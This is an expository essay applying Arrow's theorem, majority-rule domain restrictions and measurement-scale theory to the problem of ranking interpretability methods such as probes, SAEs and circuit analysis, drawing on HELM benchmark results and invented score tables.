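Other score tables are impossible because improving on one criterion requires doing worse on another. Researchers often judge a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if it behaves like the whole model on the task, complete if it includes every component that the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing else.

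Suppose a laboratory measures a circuit's completeness by the share of the used components it includes, and its minimality by how few components it has. If all candidate circuits contain only used components, a larger circuit is always more complete and less minimal, so the two rankings are exact opposites. Faithfulness can still rise or fall as a circuit grows, because an added component may counteract the others.

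If the laboratory uses only completeness and minimality, it can meet all of Arrow's other conditions by declaring every circuit tied. This ranking is consistent and never changes with other circuits' results. Neither criterion is a dictator, and weak Pareto never applies because the two criteria never agree. The ranking is also coherent, since it follows from an openly stated principle that the two criteria cancel out, but it doesn't help the laboratory choose a circuit.

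Alphabetical order also meets Arrow's other conditions here, as long as it does not always match one of the criteria. When the possible profiles are so limited, a rule can meet the conditions and still ignore the scores. The universal tie violates weak Pareto once some candidates include unused components, because a smaller circuit can then also be more complete, and the rule must rank it higher.

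*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that another trade-off is unavoidable, this one in methods that rank a model's input features by importance, such as the widely used SHAP. When two features are strongly correlated, retraining the model from a different random starting point can reverse their order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

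Caraker and colleagues consider three requirements for a ranking of features. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model relies more on j. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. (Completeness of a circuit is a different property.) No ranking can meet all three requirements if one retrained model relies more on j and another relies more on k. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

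Caraker and colleagues conclude that only two families of methods are possible, and they describe the choice as "pick two" of faithful, stable and complete. Methods that explain a single model can be faithful and complete, but their order for correlated features flips up to half the time after retraining. Methods that average over many models are stable, but they report ties between features that play the same role. The "pick two" description fits this second family only if "faithful" means never reversing a model's order. By the paper's own definition, a tie is unfaithful to any model that relies more on one of the features.

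This result rules out a score table in which one method gets full marks for faithfulness, stability and completeness when features are correlated. The methods in such a table would have been easy to rank. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* points out that scientists with very different priorities will still agree on a theory that is best in every respect. A forced trade-off removes these easy cases and leaves those where the ranking depends on priorities.

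The right priority for a feature ranking depends on what someone wants to explain. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. To explain why its model refused a loan, the lender needs a ranking that is faithful to that model. A researcher who wants to know which features matter to models of this kind would find a stable ranking more useful, even if it ties the two features.

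## Patterns of disagreement that permit a majority ranking

Majority rule breaks only one of Arrow's conditions, ordering, because some profiles lead to a cycle. A rigid criterion doesn't exclude those profiles, since the other criteria can still complete a cycle. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a pattern of disagreement that rules them out, and other economists later found more such patterns.

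### What a cycle requires

Suppose the number of criteria is odd and no criterion ties two methods. If a majority of criteria rank A above B and a majority rank B above C, at least one criterion belongs to both majorities and gives the order A, B, C. If a majority also rank C above A, the same reasoning shows that one criterion gives the order B, C, A and another gives C, A, B. Every majority cycle among three methods therefore contains Condorcet's profile, in which each method comes first on one criterion, second on another and last on another.

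*A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) shows that three of the options in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) gives a general condition that rules out cycles. Among any three methods, at least one must never come first, never come second or never come last. This condition, called value restriction, covers several narrower patterns that economists already knew.

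Sen's condition is quite demanding for a laboratory that wants a guarantee in advance. *The Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada, 1969) considers a list of allowed rankings from which each voter may choose freely. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) proves that, when the number of voters is odd and at least three, majority rule produces a ranking for every combination of choices only if the list meets Sen's condition. Such a list can contain at most four of the six possible rankings without ties for three methods, and at most 45 of the 720 for six methods.

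A single score table can fail Sen's condition and still produce a consistent majority ranking. Suppose three criteria rank the methods A > B > C, a fourth ranks them B > C > A, and a fifth ranks them C > A > B. The table fails the condition because each method is ranked first, second and third by at least one criterion. The majority ranking is still A > B > C, because the first three criteria outnumber the other two.

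### Single-peaked profiles

Black's pattern applies when the methods can be arranged along a single line, called an axis, so that every criterion has one top-ranked method and, on each side of it, ranks methods lower the further away they are. A profile of rankings that fits this pattern is called single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if she preferred 70% to 40%. Equivalently, a profile is single-peaked if, for some axis, no criterion ranks a method below both a method to its left and a method to its right.

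This prevents cycles because three methods can form a cycle only if each comes last among them on some criterion, and the one between the other two on the axis never does.

Gordienko and colleagues give a real example in *Beyond Arrow*. It compares three OpenAI language models on Human Aging, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Answer length in bytes (lower is better) |
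|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.65% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.41% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.23% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Each model is best on one metric, but the order of the rows is still an axis, because GPT-4-0613, in the middle row, never comes last. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other models on two metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106-Preview on time and length. The majority ranking is therefore GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106-Preview.

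With an odd number of criteria, the winner is the middle entry in a list of each criterion's top-ranked method, ordered along the axis and with repeats included. The majority ranking is also single-peaked on that axis, though it need not match any one criterion's ranking.

### Group-separable and nearly unanimous profiles

Inada (1964), in *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule*, extended Arrow's own conditions for consistent majorities, and Inada's work led to a pattern that needs no axis. A profile is group-separable if any set of two or more methods splits into two groups such that every criterion ranks one whole group above the other. The criteria may disagree about which group is better. In this invented example, the groups are two probes and two SAEs:

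| Place | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probe 1 | SAE 1 | Probe 2 |
| Second | Probe 2 | SAE 2 | Probe 1 |
| Third | SAE 1 | Probe 2 | SAE 2 |
| Fourth | SAE 2 | Probe 1 | SAE 1 |

The majority puts the probes above the SAEs, Probe 2 above Probe 1, and SAE 1 above SAE 2. The profile has no axis, because three different methods come last and only the two at the ends of an axis could. It still can't produce a cycle. Among any three methods, one is always ranked either above both of the others or below both, and a cycle would require that method to come second of the three in at least one ranking.

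Both patterns guarantee a majority ranking only when the number of criteria is odd. Suppose one criterion ranks three methods A, B, C from best to worst, and a second ranks them B, C, A. These rankings are single-peaked on the axis A, B, C, and they are group-separable because each puts A either above or below both other methods. But A ties with B and with C, so a consistent ranking would have B and C tied as well, whereas B beats C on both criteria.

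In the third pattern that Gordienko and colleagues study, the criteria nearly agree. A profile is distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of methods. For example, two criteria might rank the methods A, B, C, D and a third might rank them A, C, B, D. If one criterion reversed B and C while another reversed C and D, those two criteria would disagree about two pairs. All the disagreement must therefore concern the same pair of neighbours, and only the order of that pair has to be decided by majority. An even number of criteria also works, since a tie between two neighbours causes no inconsistency. Allowing two disagreements would no longer guarantee a majority ranking, because any two rankings in Condorcet's profile disagree about exactly two pairs.

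### How often language-model benchmarks have these patterns

Gordienko and colleagues searched for these patterns in results from HELM, a framework for testing language models, on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The models are ranked, and the six metrics are the criteria. Four of the metrics measure accuracy, with slightly different rules for matching a model's answer to the correct one. The other two measure running time and answer length.

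The team tested all 42 sets of three to six metrics on 83 sets of three to nine models. It chose 23 of the model sets to resemble common comparisons and drew the other 60 at random. Pairing each set of metrics with each set of models gives 3,486 settings, with 198,702 profiles across the subjects. For a baseline, the team calculated or simulated what would happen if every metric ranked the models at random.

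Separate searches showed what can go wrong. In 51 of the 57 subjects, the team found a majority cycle among some three models on some three metrics. In Formal Logic, for example, the three metrics produce Condorcet's profile:

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Answer length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

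In one cycle, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, which beats GPT-3.5, which beats GPT-4. Most subjects, 51 in all, contain a cycle, but this doesn't mean that most comparisons do. The 22 models form 1,540 groups of three, and a single cycle anywhere was enough for a subject to count.

The average-rank rule avoids cycles but, as usual, adding a model could change the order of the others. The team ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added another model. In 44 subjects, at least two of the original 15 changed order. In High School World History, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth when the team added Llama 2, although Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15.

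The main results were more encouraging:

| Property | Profiles in HELM | Random profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 69.1% | 34.7% |
| Group-separable | 76.9% | 36.6% |
| Distance-restricted to degree 1 | 28.1% | 5.4% |
| Consistent majority ranking | 93.65% | 66.64% |

The profile was single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of the settings, group-separable on all 57 in 34.7%, and distance-restricted on all 57 in 13.2%. In 46.5% of settings, at least one of the three patterns held on every subject. A pattern that held on all 57 subjects may still fail on the next one, since the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extends down to 93.7%.

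The team broke ties alphabetically for the results above. When it broke them at random instead, the share of settings that were single-peaked on every subject fell from 40.9% to 30.3%, but the share of profiles with a consistent majority ranking hardly changed.

The choice of metrics made a large difference. These are the results for sets of three:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
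|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first two rows mostly reflect duplication. If two of three criteria rank the models identically, those two criteria form a majority on every pair of models, so their shared ranking is the majority ranking regardless of the third. A benchmark with two nearly identical accuracy metrics and one speed metric is almost certain to have a consistent majority ranking, but speed has almost no influence on it.

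The third row is the best guide to criteria that compete, and its results are no better than chance. Random rankings of the same model sets on three metrics would be single-peaked 46.1% of the time, more often than the real rankings, and would give a consistent majority ranking 80% to 83% of the time, depending on the size of the model set. In the overall results, the large advantage over the random baseline therefore comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing.

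Competing criteria can still fit one of the patterns. In 760 profiles, a different method came first on each of accuracy, time and length. About a third of these profiles (256) fit at least one of the three patterns, as Human Aging does.

The team also examined two collections of results for classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. PMLB has six classifiers, with one metric for accuracy and two for robustness to errors in the data. OpenML has seven classifiers, with metrics for accuracy, training time and time on test data. The HELM row below covers only accuracy, time and length.

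| Benchmark | Profiles | At least one pattern | Consistent majority ranking | One option beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

The OpenML data show that these conditions are far from necessary. No dataset was single-peaked and only four were group-separable, but half had a consistent majority ranking and about three-quarters had a clear winner.

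Whether a majority ranking exists depends on the options being compared as well as the criteria. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports no cycles among four language models, one of which was clearly the best, and notes that cycles are more likely in larger and more varied sets of models. Gordienko and colleagues likewise found that the patterns permitting a majority ranking were less common in larger sets.

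None of these studies ranks safety methods. Faithfulness, simplicity and cost seem more like accuracy, time and length than like four versions of accuracy, so a laboratory should probably expect results closer to the bottom row for HELM's sets of three metrics. This is a guess based on a different kind of comparison, and the laboratory can replace it by testing its own score table.

### From a failed test to a shortlist

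Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure for such a test:

1. Turn the scores on each criterion into a ranking, separately for each task, and check whether the profile fits one of the three patterns. If it does on every task, use the majority rankings.
2. If it fits none of them, count the majorities anyway. If they give a consistent ranking, report it.
3. If they don't, look for an option that beats every other one.
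4. If there is none, take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Report this shortlist together with the conflicts inside it, and choose from it according to the purpose of the evaluation.
5. Check how much the result changes with different test questions or small changes in the scores.

On OpenML, 19 datasets had no overall winner, and for 18 of them the fourth step produced a shortlist of fewer than seven classifiers. For the fifth step, the team redrew the test questions at random for the 3,825 HELM profiles that had a consistent majority ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%. A laboratory can therefore be more confident when choosing a single method than when publishing the full ranking.

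For an existing table, the laboratory could skip the first step and count the majorities. The patterns are useful if it may later drop some criteria. A single-peaked or group-separable profile keeps its pattern whichever criteria the laboratory removes, so majority rule still produces a ranking as long as an odd number remain. But in the earlier example with five criteria, removing two of the three that rank the methods in the order A, B, C leaves Condorcet's cycle. Adding a method to a single-peaked or group-separable profile can break the pattern and create a cycle, even though it never changes the majority verdict on any two existing methods.

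Using the shortlist can again make the choice between two methods depend on a third. In the original invented table of three methods, the majorities form a cycle, so the shortlist contains all three. If the laboratory then chooses the most faithful method, it picks circuit analysis. Without the probe, it would have picked the SAE, which beats circuit analysis on simplicity and cheapness. The choice between circuit analysis and the SAE therefore depends on the probe, which violates the independence condition.

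Comparing methods across many tasks also requires a way to combine the majority rankings from each task. Gordienko and colleagues choose a central ranking among them, much as a median is central among numbers. Because this rule also turns several rankings into one, with tasks in place of criteria, Arrow's theorem applies to it unless the tasks' rankings are themselves restricted.

### An axis for interpretability methods

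A natural axis for interpretability methods would run from shallow methods that need few resources to deep methods that need many, with probes at one end, SAEs in the middle and circuit analysis at the other end. Low resource use would favour probes, faithfulness would favour circuit analysis, and simplicity could have its peak anywhere on the axis.

In the invented table, the cheapness and simplicity rankings fit this axis, but the faithfulness ranking doesn't, because it puts the SAE below both its neighbours. No other axis fits all three rankings either, because each method comes last on one criterion. Feld and Grofman's *Partial single peakedness* explains why a majority ranking is more likely to be consistent when more of the individual rankings fit one axis, but its general result concerns electorates that are large relative to the number of options. With three criteria, one ranking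 that doesn't fit the axis is enough to allow a cycle.

Research on compact proofs gives some support to a link between cost and depth. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied several proof strategies to each of 151 small neural networks. Proofs that took more computation gave tighter guarantees of the network's accuracy. However, proofs that used more understanding of the network's mechanism tended to be shorter, and so took less computation. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) present it as a puzzle that using more of a network's structure does not always improve the guarantee. "Costly and deep" therefore combines several things that need not go together, such as computing time, researchers' labour and detailed understanding.

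Ayonrinde and Jaburi's marks for causal mechanisms and general laws never fall from clustering to SAEs, to circuits, to compact proofs. This fits the proposed axis, but both virtues are aspects of depth, and the table has no row for cost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge SAEs somewhat better than circuits at explaining many observations together, because one set of features has to explain all the activations at a layer. If some method further along the axis did better than circuits on this virtue, its marks would have a valley at circuits.

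An axis is more plausible for different settings of one method, such as SAEs ordered by their number of active features. A laboratory would still have to check every metric it planned to use.

To see how the check works with more methods, suppose a laboratory has these invented rankings:

| Place | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Circuit analysis | SAE | Probe |
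| Second | Compact proof | Circuit analysis | SAE |
| Third | SAE | Probe | Circuit analysis |
| Fourth | Probe | Compact proof | Compact proof |

1. **Find the ends.** Only methods at the ends of an axis can come last. Here those are the probe and the compact proof. If three or more methods came last on some criterion, there would be no axis and the test could stop.
2. **Work inwards.** Set those two aside and repeat the step with the rest. The SAE and circuit analysis remain, and either could be next to the probe.
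3. **Look for valleys.** If circuit analysis were next to the probe, cheapness would rank it below both the probe and the SAE. The order probe, SAE, circuit analysis, compact proof has no valley on any criterion, so it is an axis.

Elkind and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm for larger tables. The laboratory can now be sure that the majority ranking is consistent. It places SAE first, followed by circuit analysis, probe and compact proof.

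The majority ranking here is the same as the simplicity ranking, which shows a weakness of ranking by majority. When two criteria disagree about a pair of methods, they cancel out and the third criterion decides. Faithfulness and cheapness disagree about every pair except circuit analysis and the compact proof, so simplicity decides five of the six pairs. If they were perfect opposites, simplicity would decide all six. A laboratory could think it had balanced three criteria when it had ranked the methods by simplicity alone.

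Adding a second axis, such as one from narrow methods to broad ones, would describe the methods better but would lose the guarantee of a majority ranking. Elkind and colleagues show that every profile of up to four options, including Condorcet's, is single-peaked under a standard two-axis definition.

### Small leads count as much as large ones

Even when the majority ranking is consistent, it ignores the size of every difference. Vlek notes in *Duncan Black* that the shape of the preference curves does not affect Black's result.

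In the Human Aging example, GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4-1106-Preview because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are 0.013 bytes shorter on average, even though it is more than nine percentage points less accurate. The test has 223 questions, so the total difference in length is three bytes.

A similar difference determines the winner. GPT-4-0613 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length, but its answers are only three bytes shorter over the whole test. If GPT-3.5 had been slightly more concise than GPT-4-0613, it would have won overall despite having the lowest accuracy of the three. The profile would still have been single-peaked, so checking for an axis would not have revealed this problem.

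Chatterjee and colleagues found that a weighted sum worked better than a majority-based rule for merging several explanations into one, although some of their averages cover only five instances. They don't show that the majority-based rule did worse because it ignores how large the differences between scores are. In Human Aging, that information is clearly lost, and a laboratory that cares more about seven points of accuracy than about three bytes needs a rule that uses the scores themselves.

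## Measurement scales and comparisons across criteria

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, so it doesn't apply to a rule that uses the scores themselves. But many scores have a unit or zero point that is only a convention, and a ranking should not depend on conventions. In 1970 Sen worked out how much of the information in such scores a rule can still use, and Okasha applied Sen's results to the choice between scientific theories.

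### Scores as input

Let uᵢ(x) be the score of method x on criterion i. A score table is a list of functions ⟨u₁, …, uₙ⟩, one per criterion, and an aggregation rule f turns it into an overall ranking. Four of Arrow's conditions still apply, with score tables in place of profiles, but the independence condition is weaker. The order of x and y may now depend on their actual scores, but still not on the scores of any third method.

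Adding up the scores meets all five conditions. The difficulty returns when the numbers are partly conventional. Sen expressed this as an invariance condition, which requires f to rank the methods the same way in two score tables if a permitted change of scale turns one into the other. The type of scale determines which changes are permitted.

- **Ordinal:** any change that preserves the order. Only the order has meaning.
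- **Interval:** u becomes au + b, with a > 0, as when Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. Differences can also be compared with one another.
- **Ratio:** u becomes au, with a > 0, as when kilograms become pounds. Zero is fixed, so "twice as much" has meaning.
- **Absolute:** no change at all. Counts and probabilities are examples.

*On Measurement Scales* uses temperature to illustrate the difference. A thermoscope gives only an ordinal scale, so someone using one should not average its readings to find out which of two groups of places is hotter. Someone with an interval scale can average readings, but should not conclude that one place is twice as hot as another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out these scale types and the rules for using them in 1946.

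Comparisons across criteria depend on whether each criterion can change its scale independently. Here, changing the scale means replacing each score x with ax + b, where a is positive. If each criterion can have its own a and b, neither levels nor gains are comparable across criteria. If all criteria must use the same a and b, both are comparable, and it makes sense to say that a method is more faithful than it is simple. If the criteria share a but each has its own b, a gain on one criterion is comparable with a loss on another, but levels are not comparable.

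In Arrow's framework, each criterion has an ordinal scale, which can be transformed separately from the others in any way that preserves order. Okasha points out that Arrow's independence condition is equivalent to Sen's weaker version combined with invariance under these transformations. Giving the rule numerical scores therefore doesn't help if it can use only the order of the scores on each criterion.

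### Which scales remove the impossibility

| Scale of each criterion | Comparable across criteria | Does the impossibility survive? | A rule that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Nothing | Yes | None |
| Ordinal | Levels | No | Rank methods by their lowest score |
| Interval | Nothing | Yes | None |
| Interval | Gains | No | Sum |
| Interval | Levels and gains | No | Sum, or lowest score |
| Ratio, no negative scores | Percentage gains | No | Product |
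| Ratio, negative scores allowed | Percentage gains | Yes, for continuous rules | None that is continuous |
| Ratio | Levels, gains and percentage gains | No | Sum, or lowest score |
| Absolute | Everything | No | Sum and many others |

A rule is continuous if every strict verdict survives small enough changes in the scores.

Interval scores contain more information than rankings, but on their own they don't avoid Arrow's theorem. An interval scale lets us compare differences, as in "A leads B by twice as much as B leads C". But a rule that compares A with B can use only the scores of A and B, which give a single difference on each criterion, and a change of scale can make that difference any size. Suppose A and B have faithfulness scores of 80 and 70. Replacing each score u with 0.1u + 72 turns these into 80 and 79. If each criterion has a separate interval scale, both versions contain the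 same information, so the rule has to treat a ten-point lead like a one-point lead. It can therefore use only the order of A and B on each criterion, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

Ratio scales allow a limited comparison across criteria because changing the unit does not change the ratio between two scores. Okasha gives the example of a theory that has 10% less scope than its rival but is 15% more accurate. Multiplying the scores would put this theory ahead, because its product is 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 times its rival's. Changing the unit on one criterion multiplies every method's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The economists Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark proved in 1997 that separate ratio scales avoid the impossibility if no score is negative.

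When scores are multiplied, two methods that each score zero on some criterion tie, however much they differ on the rest. This is compatible with weak Pareto but not with respect for dominance, since a method with scores of 0 and 5 dominates one with scores of 0 and 3, but the two tie.

Negative scores cause worse problems, partly because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Hedden and Nebel (2024) give another reason in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, and their argument is easiest to follow with two criteria. Suppose a baseline method scores 0 on both. A change of units can turn another method's scores of 1 and −100 into 100 and −1, while the baseline's scores stay at 0. The rule must therefore rank a method with either pair of scores the same way against the baseline. The two methods can't both be level with it, because the second is better than the first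 on both criteria. If both rank above it, the slightest gain on the first criterion outweighs any loss on the second. If both rank below it, the slightest loss on the second criterion outweighs any gain on the first.

Tsui and Weymark show that under any continuous rule, one criterion must determine the entire ranking, and the others cannot even break ties. Some discontinuous rules avoid this. One of them first groups methods by whether each score is positive, zero or negative, giving priority to the first criterion's sign, and then compares suitable products or ratios within each group. But a method whose score drops from 0.001 to −0.001 could then rank below every method in its old group.

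Some metrics used in safety research can give negative scores. Loss recovered, the SAEBench metric for reconstruction, is negative if replacing a model's activations with the SAE's output harms its predictions more than replacing them with zeros. Similarly, on a scale where a random explanation scores zero, any worse explanation gets a negative score.

### Sums, products and the choice of measure

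Suppose method A explains 90% of test cases correctly and processes 20 cases an hour, while method B explains 60% correctly and processes 32 an hour.

| Rule | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy + cases per hour | 20.9 | 32.6 | B |
| Accuracy + hundreds of cases per hour | 1.10 | 0.92 | A |
| Accuracy × cases per hour | 18 | 19.2 | B |
| Accuracy × hundreds of cases per hour | 0.18 | 0.192 | B |
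| (1 / error rate) × cases per hour | 200 | 80 | A |

Dividing the speeds by 100 reverses the ranking by sum but not the ranking by product. B has the higher product because it is 1.6 times as fast as A, while A is only 1.5 times as accurate as B.

The last row replaces accuracy with the reciprocal of the error rate. A is wrong on 10% of cases and B on 40%, so A handles 10 cases per mistake and B handles 2.5. A still ranks above B on this criterion, but its advantage is now a factor of 4, which more than offsets B's speed. The invariance condition for ratio scales does not exclude this replacement, because it is not a change of unit. If a laboratory multiplies its scores, the ranking won't depend on its choice of units, but it can still depend on how the laboratory chooses to measure each criterion.

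The purpose of the comparison sometimes settles which measure to use. Accuracy times speed is the number of correct explanations per hour, 18 for A and 19.2 for B. A laboratory that wants as many correct explanations as possible, and can easily discard the wrong ones, has a good reason to use that product. If a wrong explanation might lead the laboratory to release a dangerous model, cases per mistake is closer to what it cares about. A third measure, accuracy above chance, would suit a test on which guessing is right half the time. A would then score 0.4 and B 0.1, again a factor of 4.

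The choice between adding and multiplying scores also determines which improvements count as equal. Going from 10% to 20% accuracy is worth the same as going from 80% to 90% in a sum, but the same as going from 45% to 90% in a product, since each is a doubling. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so a laboratory that multiplies scores in effect treats equal proportional gains as equally valuable. It should have a reason for this beyond the convenience of ignoring units.

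### The scales of real safety metrics

Social choice theorists usually assume that everyone's welfare is measured on the same type of scale. Okasha notes that this would be a strange assumption about scientific criteria. People can perhaps rank theories by fruitfulness, but not say how much more fruitful one is than another, whereas the number of adjustable parameters in a statistical model is an absolute count. The scales of metrics for safety methods are just as varied.

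| Metric | Scale | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of an SAE | Ratio | The unit, which depends on the size of the model's activations |
| Number of active features | Absolute | Whether twice as many features are twice as hard to understand |
| Probe accuracy | Absolute | Whether to count successes, mistakes or gains over guessing |
| Cost in days, money or computing time | Ratio | The unit, and which of these costs matters |
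| Human ratings | Ordinal, unless the steps are equal | The size of each step |

A measure may have a stronger scale than the criterion it stands for. Forty active features are exactly twice as many as twenty, but if the criterion is how easily a person can understand the explanation, the counts may show only which of two explanations is simpler. A laboratory could then add or multiply the counts without breaking any rule about scales and still get a number that is a poor measure of simplicity.

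Error and cost are ratio scales on which lower is better, so a laboratory that multiplies the other scores should divide by these. In the invented table of three methods, faithfulness times simplicity divided by cost is 105 for the probe, 96 for the SAE and 24 for circuit analysis. Measuring cost in hours instead of days would not change this order. But a panel rated simplicity, and a stricter panel might give each method one point less. The SAE would then come first with 84, ahead of the probe with 70 and circuit analysis with 20. If the ratings form only an interval or ordinal scale, subtracting a point from each does not change the information they carry, so the new order would reflect only an arbitrary choice of numbers.

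The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues has the same problem, because it multiplies average ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Suppose one research area averages 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another averages 3.1 for both. The first ranks higher, with a score of 10 against 9.61. If the survey had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the second would rank higher, with 4.41 against 4. Averaging also requires equal steps between ratings. BetterBench averages marks of 0, 5, 10 and 15, which treats the step from ignoring an issue to acknowledging it as equal to the step from meeting a criterion partly to meeting it fully.

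### Probability and description length as common units

For some criteria, theory supplies a common unit. Bayesians judge a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, which is how plausible it is before the evidence, by its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the evidence. Suppose one explanation of a model's behaviour has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.1, and another has 0.3 for both. The second is ahead by 0.09 to 0.06. If its likelihood were 0.15, its product would drop to 0.045 and it would fall behind, although both criteria would still rank the explanations as before. The result therefore depends on the sizes of the probabilities as well as their order.

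Okasha finds that this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the priors of competing hypotheses can't add up to more than 1. The rule succeeds because it uses more information than the order of the priors and the order of the likelihoods. Okasha proves that even within these limits on probabilities, Arrow's impossibility result would still apply to a rule that used only those orders.

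The Bayesian rule of multiplying a hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood also has a justification that an invented exchange rate lacks. By the laws of probability, the product is proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true given the evidence, so anyone who accepts the two inputs and wants to rank hypotheses by that probability has to multiply them.

Description length expresses the same idea in bits. An efficient code can describe something of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Taking logarithms of the Bayesian product gives

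total length = −log₂ P(E) − log₂ P(x | E).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation E, and the second is the number needed to record the observations x for someone who already knows E. A simpler explanation reduces the first term, and a better fit reduces the second. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hard-to-vary formula, log Acc(E) − k(E), is the negative of this total if the logarithm has base 2 and k is the length of E in bits. Their test is pass or fail, but the formula's value can be used to rank any two explanations of the same data.

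Suppose one explanation takes 400 bits to state and leaves 1,000 bits of data to record, while a more detailed one takes 700 and leaves 600. The detailed explanation is better because its total is lower, at 1,300 bits rather than 1,400. Simplicity and fit are both measured in bits, so they can be added without deciding how much simplicity a gain in fit is worth. With half as much data, the detailed explanation would total about 1,000 bits and the shorter one about 900, so the shorter one would be better. This dependence on the amount of data is reasonable, since a detailed explanation needs more evidence to justify its details.

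MDL-SAEs apply the principle to sparse autoencoders. To describe one activation, a researcher has to name each active feature, state its strength and correct the remaining error. A name takes 12 bits in a dictionary of 4,096 features and 16 bits in one of 65,536. If a strength takes 8 bits, then 30 active features from the smaller dictionary take 600 bits, the same as 25 from the larger one. Counting active features alone would have favoured the larger dictionary. Description length also penalises a useless SAE that has a separate feature for every activation, because its dictionary is as long as the data, even though its codes are short.

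The result can also depend on the coding language. Suppose the detailed explanation relies on the idea of a component that copies names, and the language has a short word for it. In a language without that word, the explanation might take 200 more bits, bringing its total to 1,500, and it would lose the comparison. For general-purpose programming languages, a standard theorem limits this effect. The length of the shortest program for anything differs between two languages by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator. A real advantage in fit grows with the amount of data and eventually exceeds that constant, but a small experiment on one circuit has too little data to guarantee this.

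In Bayesian terms, choosing a language means choosing a prior, so two researchers with different languages have Kuhn's problem in a new form. They may still have reasons for their choice. For example, if the aim is an explanation people can understand, the language should have short words for ideas its readers already know.

Measuring two criteria in the same unit doesn't always settle how much of one to trade for the other. Okasha describes the Akaike criterion, a rule for choosing between statistical models that scores each one by its log-likelihood minus its number of adjustable parameters. Under this rule, an extra parameter is worth including only if it raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1. Under another common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, the increase must exceed half the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is about 3.5 for 1,000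 points. With that many points, a parameter that raises the log-likelihood by 2 is worth including under Akaike's rule but not under the Bayesian one. Akaike's rule is for predicting new data well, and the Bayesian one is for finding the most probable model. Neither rule accounts for researcher-days, which no code converts into bits.

### How often such scales exist

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, Stegenga (2015) objects that these examples are too narrow to rescue theory choice in general. Counting parameters works for statistical models, but when biologists disagreed in the 1940s about whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. He argues that most criteria give only a ranking of most theories, and that nothing about one criterion is comparable with another.

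He also questions the measures that do exist. A standard measure of fit adds up the squares of the errors, but scientists could just as well add up their fourth powers. This choice can even change how explanations rank. Suppose one explanation makes errors of 3 and 0, and another makes two errors of 2.2. The squares add up to 9 and 9.68, so the first explanation fits better. The fourth powers add up to 81 and about 47, so the second fits better.

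Stegenga objects that the Bayesian example leaves out simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. If these criteria help determine the prior, combining them into a probability requires a rule, and Arrow's theorem would apply to that rule too.

Okasha replies that Stegenga makes a technical mistake in holding that two criteria must share a scale to be compared. Tsui and Weymark's result shows that separate ratio scales are enough if scores are never negative. Okasha also separates two questions that Stegenga conflates: which measure of fit to use, and which changes of scale preserve that measure's information. He sees little disagreement on the main question, since he had claimed only that richer information helps in some cases.

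Okasha is right about the mathematics, but the choice of measure still matters when producing a ranking, because no theorem about scales prevents that choice from changing the order. Replacing accuracy with cases per mistake reversed the order of A and B.

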